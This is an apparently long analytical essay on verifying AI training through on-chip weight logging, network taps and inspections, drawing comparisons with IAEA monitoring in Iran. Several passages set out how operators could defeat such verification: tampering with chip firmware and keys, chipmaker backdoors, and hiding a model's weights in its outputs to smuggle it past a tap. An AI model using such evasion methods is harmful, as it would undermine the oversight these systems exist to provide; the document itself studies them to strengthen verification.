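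| What the operator or chip stores | One chip, one year | 100,000 chips, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of 32 bytes | 1.2 kilobytes | 117 megabytes |
| Shards of one billion weights | 73 gigabytes | 7.3 petabytes |
| The chip's entire memory | 2.9 terabytes | 292 petabytes |

This saving depends on the firmware being able to locate the weights, which was still an open problem in 2025. If inspectors instead had every chip copy its whole memory, the operator would need about 40 times as much storage as in the example.

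The transcripts could take up more space than the shards. Shavit writes that a single checkpoint may require terabytes, and that it should include the running averages as well as the weights. Adam, a common training method, keeps two such averages for each weight, so at four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would take up 12 terabytes. Saving one every day for a year would take about 4.4 petabytes, compared with about 0.3 petabytes for the shards from the same run, on 4,000 chips with a billion weights each.

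Saving a checkpoint once a week would cut the 4.4 petabytes to about 0.6, but the stretches of training between checkpoints would be seven times as long. Inspectors would need more computing power to rerun a stretch, and the result would drift further from the original.

### How long the operator must keep them

Shavit wants inspectors to be able to find violations from "the past few months" but does not set a retention period. A rule to keep each transcript until inspectors check it would not work, because they choose chips at random. In one of Shavit's examples, they examine 60 chips a year from an operator that owns 100,000, so most of the chips would wear out before anyone inspected them. The operator therefore needs a date after which it may delete its transcripts.

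The 30-day monitoring period would be too short a time to keep the records. A training run can last a year, and checking a snapshot from its last day requires a transcript that goes back to the first day. It would make more sense to count the retention period from the end of the run. Shavit aims to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, so keeping the records for a few months after the run ends would leave time for an investigation.

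Developers would have to keep some transcripts much longer, because inspectors also need an older model's history when a new run starts from it. If a developer kept building on a model for three years after training it, it would have to keep that model's transcript and protect the old checkpoints from theft for all three years.

Ten years of hashes would take up only about 12 kilobytes, so a chip could still hold a snapshot's hash long after the operator had legitimately deleted the shard. The rules would have to specify which old hashes an operator no longer has to explain.

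### Iran keeps the recordings

Iran kept monitoring records and did not release them to the IAEA. The dispute grew out of the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment, which the United States withdrew from in 2018 before reimposing sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law to press the United States to lift the sanctions, and on 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would end the agreement's extra monitoring on 23 February.

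On 21 February the IAEA and Iran reached a temporary arrangement, set out in a joint statement in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The agency would continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months, under terms in an unpublished technical annex. The equipment would keep recording, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021) reports that Iran's atomic energy organization said it would hand over the data if Iran got sanctions relief, and erase them if the sanctions were not fully lifted within three months.

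The arrangement covered the online enrichment monitor at Natanz, a flow meter at a heavy water plant and the cameras the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that it did not affect about 40 other cameras that Iran had to accept under its basic safeguards agreement. Inspectors also kept regular access to the enrichment plants. In August 2022, they verified 36.5 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% at a storage area in Isfahan.

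The agency mainly lost information about how many centrifuges Iran was making. The cameras had filmed workshops that produced rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge parts. Without the recordings, the agency could not be sure that Iran had declared every centrifuge it built, and undeclared ones could equip a secret plant.

In May, Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement to 24 June. A few days later, Iran wrote that it had decided to keep the data for up to a month but had not extended the understanding. The IAEA asked what would happen after that, and Iran did not answer by the deadline. The Iran Primer reports that on 25 June Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, called keeping the recordings a "political decision" and denied that the IAEA was entitled to them. The agency later heard informally that its equipment was still running and that Iran was still storing the data.

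### The missing camera memory at Karaj

On 23 June 2021, the day before the extension ended, an apparent attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran, which blamed Israel, removed the agency's four cameras from the workshop, and inspectors did not see them until 4 September. One camera was destroyed, another was severely damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three of the cameras and sealed them without examining the contents. The IAEA reported that the destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

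The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in December that the agency doubted the footage was missing, according to Business Recorder. An Iranian official replied that the attack had destroyed the memory, according to *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. An attack could destroy a storage device, but so could someone who wanted to hide what the camera had filmed.

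The IAEA's other equipment in Iran was also at risk. The agency's standard practice is to service equipment at least every three months if it does not regularly transmit data to Vienna, and that deadline passed around 24 August. On 12 September the agency and Iran agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media. The used media would stay in Iran, sealed by both the agency and Iran's atomic energy organization.

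Inspectors did this work from 20 to 22 September at every location except Karaj. When they arrived there on 26 September to install new cameras, Iran refused them entry, which the IAEA considered a breach of the agreement. Iran accepted new cameras for Karaj on 15 December, under a deal that also let its security and judicial officials examine a sample camera.

The new cameras went in before the end of the year, after the workshop had gone about six months without any. The IAEA could not rule out that the workshop had made parts during that time. The agency also still had no access to the images. An Iranian official said the agency could not see the Karaj images until the sanctions ended, according to AFP's *Iran says UN can't see nuclear images until sanctions end* (2021). Gambrell's *UN Watchdog Installs New Cameras At Iran Centrifuge Workshop* (2022) reported that Iran applied similar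 terms to a new underground workshop at Natanz in April 2022.

### How the agency lost the record

Iran told the IAEA on 8 June 2022 that the extra equipment would be removed. Between 9 and 11 June, inspectors took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter, and stored them at each location under IAEA seal.

IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains why removing every camera did more damage than the loss of footage at Karaj. Without the Karaj footage, the agency could no longer recover a full record of the rotor tubes and bellows that Iran had made. But if Iran later declared its production and stocks, the agency could still compare the declaration with the rest of the footage. Removing the cameras threatened that comparison too. The agency thought it might still be able to make the comparison if it could reinstall the equipment within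 three to four weeks.

By early September, more than 12 weeks had passed. The IAEA said it would now need additional safeguards measures and all of Iran's related records to rebuild its knowledge. It would also have to check whether its own sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all of that went well, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

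A recording of past production is of limited use for working out the present stock. Suppose the cameras showed that Iran made 5,000 rotor tubes up to June 2022. If nobody watched the workshops over the next year, Iran could have made another 1,000 or another 10,000, and the footage would not show which. In May 2025, before Israel and the United States attacked Iran, the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

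The attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June 2025. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists damage at a research center in Tehran, the Karaj workshop and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. Inspectors had left sealed cameras and recordings at the Tehran center and at workshops in Isfahan in 2022. If the recordings were still there, the attacks may have destroyed some of them.

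The IAEA then also lost track of the uranium, after it withdrew its inspectors and Iran enacted a law on 2 July suspending cooperation. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of high enriched uranium within one month. The IAEA says it told Iran on 30 July that the agency's check of the declared stock was overdue.

Iran let inspectors into most of the undamaged facilities at least once after the attacks. But in a letter of 2 February 2026, it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression, Israel National News reported. A new war began on 28 February and also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

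In November 2026 the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors. Inspectors had also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, though they had planned to go on the day the attacks began. The IAEA told its members that it was increasingly concerned about this plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks, according to Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

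### Local storage

The seals on the Iranian recordings protected them against secret changes but did not let the agency take them out of the country. Iran could therefore offer the data in exchange for sanctions relief and threaten to erase them. An operator that holds all the shards and transcripts would have similar leverage, because inspectors cannot recover a shard from its hash.

Karaj also shows the danger of keeping the only copy of the records at the monitored site. A fire in a data center could destroy the chips, the hashes in their memory, and the shards on nearby disks. Shavit says that if many of one operator's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, inspectors can investigate whether the operator is lying. They might face the same uncertainty that the IAEA did over the missing camera memory.

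Backup copies would remove much of that uncertainty. An operator could encrypt its shards and transcripts, deposit a copy in another country and keep the key. No single fire or attack would then destroy every copy, and nobody else could read the files. The operator could still refuse to supply the key, so the backup would guard only against accidents and false claims of accidents.

In some ways a chip log would be easier to keep than the camera recordings in Iran. The agency's equipment needed servicing every three months, while a chip would need only about a kilobyte a year to store its hashes. A gap in the log would also do less harm if the training continued after it. Suppose a run lasts 200 days and the log is missing for days 50 to 100. To account for a snapshot from day 150, the operator would still need a transcript covering everything from day 1, including the missing period. The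 operator could benefit from the gap only if it finished the forbidden run during the gap or stopped using monitored chips afterwards.

### Sending the hashes to a server

If Iran's cameras had sent their pictures to Vienna, the agency would have had everything up to the day Iran cut the connection, and would have known at once if a camera stopped. But Iran might not have agreed to this, and if the agency had insisted, it might have got no recordings at all. The measures Iran ended in February 2021 included the use of "modern technologies", and Iran probably accepted the temporary arrangement because the data stayed in the country.

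In Shavit's design, a chip that must wait for the server's confirmation cannot continue training if the operator cuts the connection. The IAEA lacked this advantage because Iran's centrifuges kept running whether or not the cameras did. In a run on 100,000 chips, with a snapshot about every nine seconds, one frozen chip would soon hold up all the others. This safeguard works only if the operator cannot defeat the firmware.

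The same feature could make operators reluctant to accept the server. A fault in the server or a cyberattack on it could halt the largest training runs within seconds, and whoever controlled it could halt them deliberately. A government might not give a foreign inspectorate that power over its leading AI companies. As a compromise, chips could store the hashes themselves, send them in batches, and keep running for a few days if the connection failed. The operator could then train without reporting for those few days, but the hashes would still be on the chips.

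The server would also receive more information than the hashes contain. Each signed message would identify a chip and show when it was in use. After a few weeks, whoever ran the server could estimate how many chips an operator was using and when a large run had started. Sending the messages in batches, like the weekly or monthly reports that Boyer and colleagues considered for enrichment plants, would reduce this problem if the messages didn't include exact times.

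Sending full shards to the server would keep the operator from withholding them, but it would give an outsider pieces of every model. In practice the server would hold only hashes, so inspectors would still need the operator's cooperation to find out what a run was for.

### Treating a refusal as evidence

Shavit's comparison with a financial audit, in which a refusal counts as a sign of guilt, fits a company subject to its own government. The law can require the company to keep records, and a regulator can fine it or bring criminal charges if they are missing. A state that refuses an international inspector faces no comparable authority.

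Iran told the IAEA in advance that it would end the extra monitoring, and its officials said openly that the agency could not have the recordings. Shavit, by contrast, assumes an operator that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. The design requires the operator's continuous participation and consent, so it provides no technical remedy if the operator openly withdraws.

Iran also gave reasons that did not amount to an admission of guilt. It first described the extra monitoring as voluntary and made the recordings conditional on sanctions relief, then later pointed to the attacks on its facilities. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador Reza Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press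 TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

The IAEA has been more cautious than Shavit's rule would suggest. In 2026 it described its lack of access to the uranium as a matter of "proliferation concern" and of compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement, according to Shafaq News. That is a serious charge, but not a finding that Iran diverted uranium. A government that wants a bomb would withhold the information, but so might one that fears its enemies will use it to choose targets. Iran has also expressed concern about leaks, complaining to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program.

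An AI operator could similarly argue that a rival's intelligence service had penetrated the inspectorate, or that the trusted cluster was no longer secure. Some of these claims would be true. Refusing to provide records would be stronger evidence of a violation if the rules had already removed most of the innocent explanations, by requiring operators to store the records for a set period and keep backup copies, and by naming a neutral place where inspectors could do their checks.

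The rules would also have to allow for accidental losses, such as disk failures. At Shavit's rate, a chip takes about three snapshots in 30 days. If accidents destroyed 1% of shards independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But if the operator kept all three on one disk, a single failure could destroy them. Inspectors could reasonably excuse a few scattered losses and become suspicious if most of the missing shards came from the same group of chips or the same month.

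The penalty for an unexplained loss of records would have to be about as severe as the penalty for the worst violation the loss could conceal. If an operator would lose its chips for training a forbidden model but only pay a fine for losing the transcript, a guilty operator would destroy the transcript and pay the fine. A penalty that severe would be harsh on an honest operator that lost its records in a fire, which is another reason to require backups.

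With a central server, if an operator refused to hand over records, inspectors could withhold the confirmations its chips need to keep training. This sanction would be quicker than any the IAEA had in Iran, but it would be hard to reconcile with Shavit's description of the system as non-coercive.

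## What would stop the owner from tampering with the chip's log?

An operator could appear to cooperate with inspectors while making the chip log too little or log something false. This would be harder to notice than a refusal to hand over records. Shavit's design relies on several security features to make such tampering hard, and on physical inspection to catch an operator who gets past them.

### Protections on the chip

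Each chip needs a permanent identity. The manufacturer burns a serial number into the chip, and the register of chip ownership lists that number. An operator who could change the number could renumber an idle chip and present it in place of the one inspectors had picked. Scher and Thiergart consider a basic serial number too easy to fake, and would tie the identity to a secret key inside the chip or to tiny manufacturing irregularities that nobody can copy.

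The chip must also check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware whenever it starts, a process called secure boot. Otherwise an operator could install a version that takes no snapshots.

Even with the check in place, the chip could accept old firmware that lacks logging, because any such version the manufacturer signed still has a valid signature. The chip therefore needs rollback protection, which stops it from returning to an earlier version after an update.

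Rollback protection has no effect until the operator installs the update. An operator could train for 11 months on the old firmware and switch to the new one the day before inspectors arrived. The log would then be almost empty. That would look suspicious, because at Shavit's rate a chip that worked for 330 days should have about 33 snapshots, but the operator could say the chip had been switched off. Shavit would therefore have each chip attest, well before any inspection, that it is already running the new firmware.

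The chip uses a secret key to sign these statements and any hashes it sends to the inspectors' server. An operator who extracted the key could sign false hashes on an ordinary computer and send them as if they came from the chip. Storing the hashes in the chip's memory as well as on the server would be safer, because an inspector could compare the two lists, and a stolen key alone does not let anyone rewrite the chip's memory.

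Some AI chips cannot attest to their firmware. Shavit suggests permanently joining such a chip to a host processor that can, and letting the host run the logging.

### What physical access changes

These features mainly protect against software attacks. Shavit concedes that they are much weaker against an owner who can take the chip to a laboratory.

Existing security features may not stop the owner, partly because engineers developed them for a different purpose. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has largely meant protecting users' secrets from outsiders, whereas a monitored chip has to resist tampering by its own user. In commercial processors, researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas that attestation relies on. The equipment for studying and altering circuits is also getting cheaper.

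O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if tampering costs more than some attackers can afford.

Shavit's design needs only tamper evidence, meaning that an inspector can detect tampering afterwards. That is enough to deter an operator who has to appear compliant, but it would not deter a government willing to be caught.

Physical attacks are also slow. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that a state's laboratories could alter or read individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. A laboratory that could falsify one chip's log a day without leaving a trace would need almost 11 years to get through the 4,000 H100s in Shavit's trillion-weight example. Any chip it left unaltered could expose the run if inspectors picked it.

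This argument assumes that breaking into one chip does not help with the next. If every chip of the same model shared a signing key, an operator who extracted the key from one chip could forge messages from all of them, so each chip needs its own key.

### Examining a chip

For each chip in their random sample, inspectors first check that the serial number matches the one they asked for, which confirms that the operator has not secretly sold the chip. They then read the hashes from the chip's log to compare with what the operator reported. Finally, they look for signs of physical tampering with the logging, for example with the part that checks firmware signatures.

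Inspectors can examine the chips in the data center or at a neutral site. AI chips usually sit in servers that technicians can easily remove, and the operator can take out the storage drives before shipping a server. Shavit expects security-conscious operators to prefer shipping servers out to letting inspectors in. Shipping would give the operator a chance to work on the chip before the inspectors saw it, so the inspectors would probably want to seal the server before it left, much as the IAEA seals cylinders.

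Shavit suggests tamper-evident packaging to make the damage from a physical attack harder to hide. O'Gara and colleagues suggest mounting components so that nobody can take them apart and reassemble them unnoticed, or embedding them in a material that is difficult to work with.

They also describe an enclosure that acts as its own key. No two enclosures are exactly alike, and a circuit can measure the small differences and turn them into a number. The device uses that number to unlock its stored secrets each time it starts. Drilling into the enclosure changes the measurement, so the secrets stay locked even if the drilling happened while the power was off.

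Some attacks may leave no trace. In a side-channel attack, an attacker can work out a secret key from external signs of the chip's activity, such as changes in its power use, without damaging the chip. Shavit therefore lists resistance to such attacks among the priorities for chip designers.

According to O'Gara and colleagues, the smaller features and additional layers of modern chips make it harder for an attacker to find the right circuit, but also harder for a defender to find a malicious change. Ansari mentions cutting through a chip to study its cross-section as one way to detect an attack. That destroys the chip, so inspectors could do it to only a few.

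An imperfect examination would also mean more inspections. Shavit calculates how many chips to sample by assuming that examiners catch every tampered chip in the sample. If they recognized tampering only half the time, they would need to sample roughly twice as many chips to have the same chance of finding a violation.

### Chips that erase their own keys

With tamper evidence alone, an operator who breaks into a chip can use it until an inspector examines it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a faster response. The manufacturer would put the AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor that handles verification. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports. It could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

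The logging itself need not change much. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes Shavit's snapshots as one use for such a device, with the hashes in secure hardware. In one variant, the log works like an airplane's flight recorder and stays with the operator unless there is an incident. The paper also warns that audits could take skilled engineers a long time, because they would have to check that nobody had subtly designed a program to hide a violation.

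An enclosure that reacts to intrusion can also give false alarms. If each enclosure gave one every 100 years, a data center with 100,000 chips would have almost three a day, and each alarm could wipe the keys of a chip that nobody had touched. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt training on a large cluster. A sealed enclosure also makes repairs harder, and it has to let out the heat from a chip that draws hundreds of watts, without giving an attacker a way in. Electronic sensors need power at all times, possibly even during shipping.

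### Trusting the chipmaker

Intact hardware and correctly signed firmware show only that a chip is as its manufacturer made it, so inspectors must also trust the manufacturer. Shavit notes that a chipmaker could collude with an operator and sign firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging. The chip would accept this firmware, attest correctly that it was running an approved version, and pass a physical examination.

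The hidden change could also be in the circuits. In a supply-chain attack, someone alters a product before it reaches the customer. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from governments than laboratory attacks on finished chips, because a single change to the design can spread through an entire production run. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a built-in monitor to protect AI hardware from attacks that flip bits in memory, warns that malicious circuitry added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip, including its own.

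How much this matters depends on who makes the chips and who inspects them. An American regulator that inspects an American company using Nvidia chips has legal power over both the company and Nvidia. A Chinese inspector in the same data center would have to consider whether the US government had asked Nvidia for help. American inspectors would have the same worry about a Chinese company that trained its models on Chinese chips.

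Shavit does not claim to solve the problem of supply-chain attacks, but recommends that chipmakers use open designs for the root of trust. The rest of the chip's security, including the protection of its keys and the check on its firmware, depends on this small component. Experts who distrust a chipmaker can search a published design for backdoors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one open root of trust. Another, Caliptra, comes from the Open Compute Project, through which companies share hardware designs. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to integrate Caliptra.

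An open design is only a partial answer, because it does not show that the factory followed it. The missing step is to scan a finished chip's layout and check that it matches the design, which Baker and colleagues listed as a research problem in 2025. They also called for thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot and on-chip tamper-proofing, and for leading AI chips to adopt them.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors evaluate the designs and then test a few randomly chosen chips. A small group of experts from each country could do the work, under strict security to protect the chipmaker's secrets.

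Inspectors would be more likely to pick a chip with a targeted backdoor if they sampled the operator's chips rather than the factory's output. Suppose a factory makes a million chips and puts a backdoor in only the 4,000 that one operator will use for a forbidden run. If inspectors tested 100 chips at the factory, they would have a 33% chance of picking at least one of the 4,000. If the operator owned 100,000 chips, including those 4,000, and inspectors tested 100 of them, the chance would be 98%. In either case, they would still have to recognize the backdoor.

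### How secure are today's chips?

In a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium. "Medium" means a measure needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. The table gives their ratings for logging and for the measures that would protect it.

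| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chips for tampering | High | Less than 1 year |
| Secure chip identity | High | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Secure signing on the chip | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Evaluating designs and testing sample chips | Medium | 1–4 years |
| On-chip weight logging | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
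| Rollback protection | Medium | 2–5 years |

The estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of them. Some measures also depend on others. Inspecting chips for tampering has the shortest estimate, but they call it easy only if the chips are already tamper-evident, and making them so could take up to five years.

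Several of these features exist in some form. Nvidia's H100 appears to have rollback protection, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure enough. They also warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. In 2025, Baker and colleagues similarly described the security challenges for on-chip verification as "severe" and noted that insecure chips might need replacing.

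Much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of testing. O'Gara and colleagues report that engineers have many techniques against tampering but have not tried them extensively on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with programmable chips if AI chipmakers will not cooperate.

The assessment had not changed much by April 2026, when Ansari classified methods such as Shavit's as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms for metering computation, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If logging also needed new chips, it could face a similar delay.

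Chipmakers have some commercial reasons to improve security anyway. Shavit expects demand for secure chips to grow as models become more expensive and more worth stealing, and cloud companies may want to prove to customers that their data never left the chips. But this demand is for protection from thieves and cloud companies. A company that owns its chips has little reason to pay for security that stops it from tampering with them.

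Until better chips arrive, inspectors could compensate with more physical access. Scher and Thiergart think weight logging would probably be useful even on existing chips. They also propose cameras in data centers to show whether anyone removes or modifies a chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report still lists logging chip activity for later auditing as one way to verify that a data center is not doing a large training run.

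### Replacing a broken signature scheme

A signature scheme can also have a mathematical weakness. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement does not mention AI chips, but if a chip used a signature scheme with such a weakness, an operator might be able to forge signatures without touching the chip, leaving no damage for inspectors to find.

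The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. A chip can switch to a new scheme only if its designers allowed for it. Ansari notes that when a cryptographic method is built into the hardware, abandoning it can mean replacing the hardware. Chips that have to keep trustworthy logs for years therefore need signature schemes that the manufacturer can update. The manufacturer would also have to make the change before anyone could forge signatures under the old scheme, because the chip would use that scheme to verify the update.

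## Does the recorder have to be inside the chip?

The IAEA installs its own instruments in a plant, whereas Shavit's log is part of the operator's chip. The difference matters most when the recorder has a flaw. The agency can swap a faulty camera without touching a centrifuge, but a flaw in a chip's circuits usually means replacing the whole processor. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023 alone, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

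A chipmaker also has to trade security against speed and release dates, and its customers mostly pay for speed. A separate recorder can be slow and simple, and it can come from a supplier the inspectors choose. But inspectors then have to infer what the chip was doing from data recorded outside it.

### Four places for a recorder

Firmware has the most direct access because it can copy the weights from the chip's memory, but a separate secure processor attached to the chip could keep much the same record. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

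Reaching the data is the hard part. An AI chip exchanges terabytes a second with its memory and with neighboring chips. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia's fastest links between chips are proprietary. Baker and colleagues conclude that a device recording this traffic would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the server. Links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, and their designs are more open. A device that saved everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples.

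The third option is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. Taps can go on the links between servers or on the few external cables that connect the data center to other networks. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the external cables would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a data center, and that optical taps on the links between servers would add about 0.2 to 1.5%. The German stock exchange already uses similar equipment to record its network traffic.

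Tapping an optical fiber is fairly easy because a passive splitter can divert some of the light. Short links inside a rack often use copper, and a tap there needs electronics that read and copy the signal. Cankaya expects such a tap to take at least a year and to need help from the company that makes the switches or the signal-boosting chips. For links through Nvidia's own switches, that company is Nvidia, which also makes the AI chips.

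A boundary tap avoids this problem but records only what enters and leaves the building. An operator could still train a forbidden model inside, but the tap is meant to stop them from getting it out unnoticed.

The last option, cameras and inspectors, needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors read on site, modeled on the IAEA's. They also suggest visits during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Cameras can show whether someone has unplugged a tap or opened a server, but not what a chip computed.

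| Place | Readiness | Chips already sold | Secrets at risk | Dependence on the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | No working prototype of weight logging by April 2026 | Some at best, with weak security | Weights and code, when inspectors check a snapshot | High |
| Attached device | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned parts | Yes, for some versions | Weights or traffic between chips, if someone compromises the device | Moderate to high |
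| Network tap | Parts are on sale, but the secure version is untested | Yes | Customers' requests and model outputs; also weights and training data for internal taps | Low at the boundary, higher for copper links inside |
| Cameras and inspectors | Available now | Yes | Building layout, equipment and staff movements | None |

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification rather than choosing one place for the recorder. Each layer should eventually be able to expose a violation even if the other five fail.

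To do that, a layer has to show whether the declared work happened as the operator described it, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known data centers did any large undeclared work, and whether the operator has any undeclared data centers.

| Layer | Evidence | Failure elsewhere that it helps to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of models, data and code | Outside measurements that are too imprecise |
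| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | Chips with broken or backdoored security |
| Analog sensors | Power draw and other physical readings, combined with reruns of declared work | Broken chip security, and traffic that inspectors cannot decrypt |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | A conspiracy to defeat the technical layers |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' answers | Staff who know of a violation but do not report it |
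| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | An operator that refuses to cooperate or hides a site |

None of the recorders can by itself find a data center that inspectors don't know about, so Baker and colleagues add other measures to the three technical layers. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to their destruction, or manufacturers could build chips and servers that block forbidden work.

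Measurements from sensors outside the chip can be too imprecise to reveal hidden work. Inspectors would count the hours that chips were active and compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken. Suppose they believe that nobody can run this work at more than 40% of a chip's theoretical speed, but the operator has found a way to reach 50%. The declared work then takes only 80% of the expected time. In a data center with 100,000 chips, this frees the equivalent of 20,000 chips for hidden work. Also running at 50% of theoretical speed, those chips could finish Shavit's trillion-weight run in about five months. The faster method might change the pattern of power use enough for inspectors to notice, but they could not count on that.

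The three layers that depend on people need much less preparation. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. The published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 names, and the one for Google's Gemini has 1,254. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues would have the operator regularly send staff to a building that the inspectors secure, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. But a government might use only a small group of loyal, closely watched people, and the number it needs may fall as AI does more of the work.

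The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and sensors would both probably send their data to small trusted clusters for analysis, and someone who compromised those clusters could defeat both layers. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around all three technical layers until research made substantial progress. They treat cameras as a supplement because an operator could evade them if inspectors had nothing else.

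### The 2026 system overview

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, develops the network tap into a complete system. The system is meant for an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. Each side assumes that the other's government and companies are working together, and neither trusts any chip the other has made. The equipment has to be installable in existing data centers within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware.

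Suppose a customer asks a model to translate a letter. The request travels along a fiber to a group of servers, and the translation comes back the same way. A tap on the fiber hashes all the traffic in small batches. It runs no software and doesn't try to separate the letter from other traffic, so an attacker has very little to exploit.

Only the hashes go to the inspectors. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, equipment that the operator controls receives the hashes and sends them on at its own pace. A second splitter lets the inspectors check that this equipment has not changed the hashes.

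The operator stores the traffic itself and a list of what each group of hashes represents. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into an auditing facility in the same building. The facility contains at least three small computing clusters, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model and tests whether the use was allowed. A result can leave the facility only if all three agree.

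This replaces Shavit's single cluster, which both sides had to trust. Rerunning a large model still takes a fast AI chip, and such a chip is too complicated for anyone to vet fully. Cankaya proposes giving the chip the request but not the expected answer. A much simpler trusted device then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A compromised chip could not fake a match, because it would not have the recorded answer.

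Physical security takes over much of the work that seals and secret keys do in on-chip designs. Guards and sensors continuously monitor:

- who enters the data center and which devices they touch
- the cables that connect the taps
- the outer perimeter
- any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers.

Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect. The simplest type of splitter, for example, is two glass fibers fused together, and an inspector can check the joint with a microscope. A seal may add protection, but forging one is not enough to defeat the system.

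The overview also includes an optional test of the servers' memory. Inspectors would fill the memory with random data and demand randomly chosen pieces back immediately. If the operator had kept a hidden model there, some of the random data would have to be stored elsewhere and would take longer to fetch. Reading a server's own memory takes roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can measure this difference reliably.

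As in Shavit's design, the operator holds the full records and could refuse to produce them. Cankaya also rules out sending confidential data out of the building, even encrypted, so there could be no backup abroad.

### Getting around a network tap

A tap is useful only if all traffic passes through it and the inspectors can account for what it records. An operator might hide a stolen or forbidden model in traffic that looks normal, for example in message fields whose exact values do not matter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that overwrites such fields with random numbers. The two sides generate the numbers jointly, so neither can use them to send a message.

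The model's answers are a larger problem. If inspectors tolerate small differences between a rerun and the original, an operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each word or word fragment. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 fragments a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring reruns to match the original exactly would prevent this.

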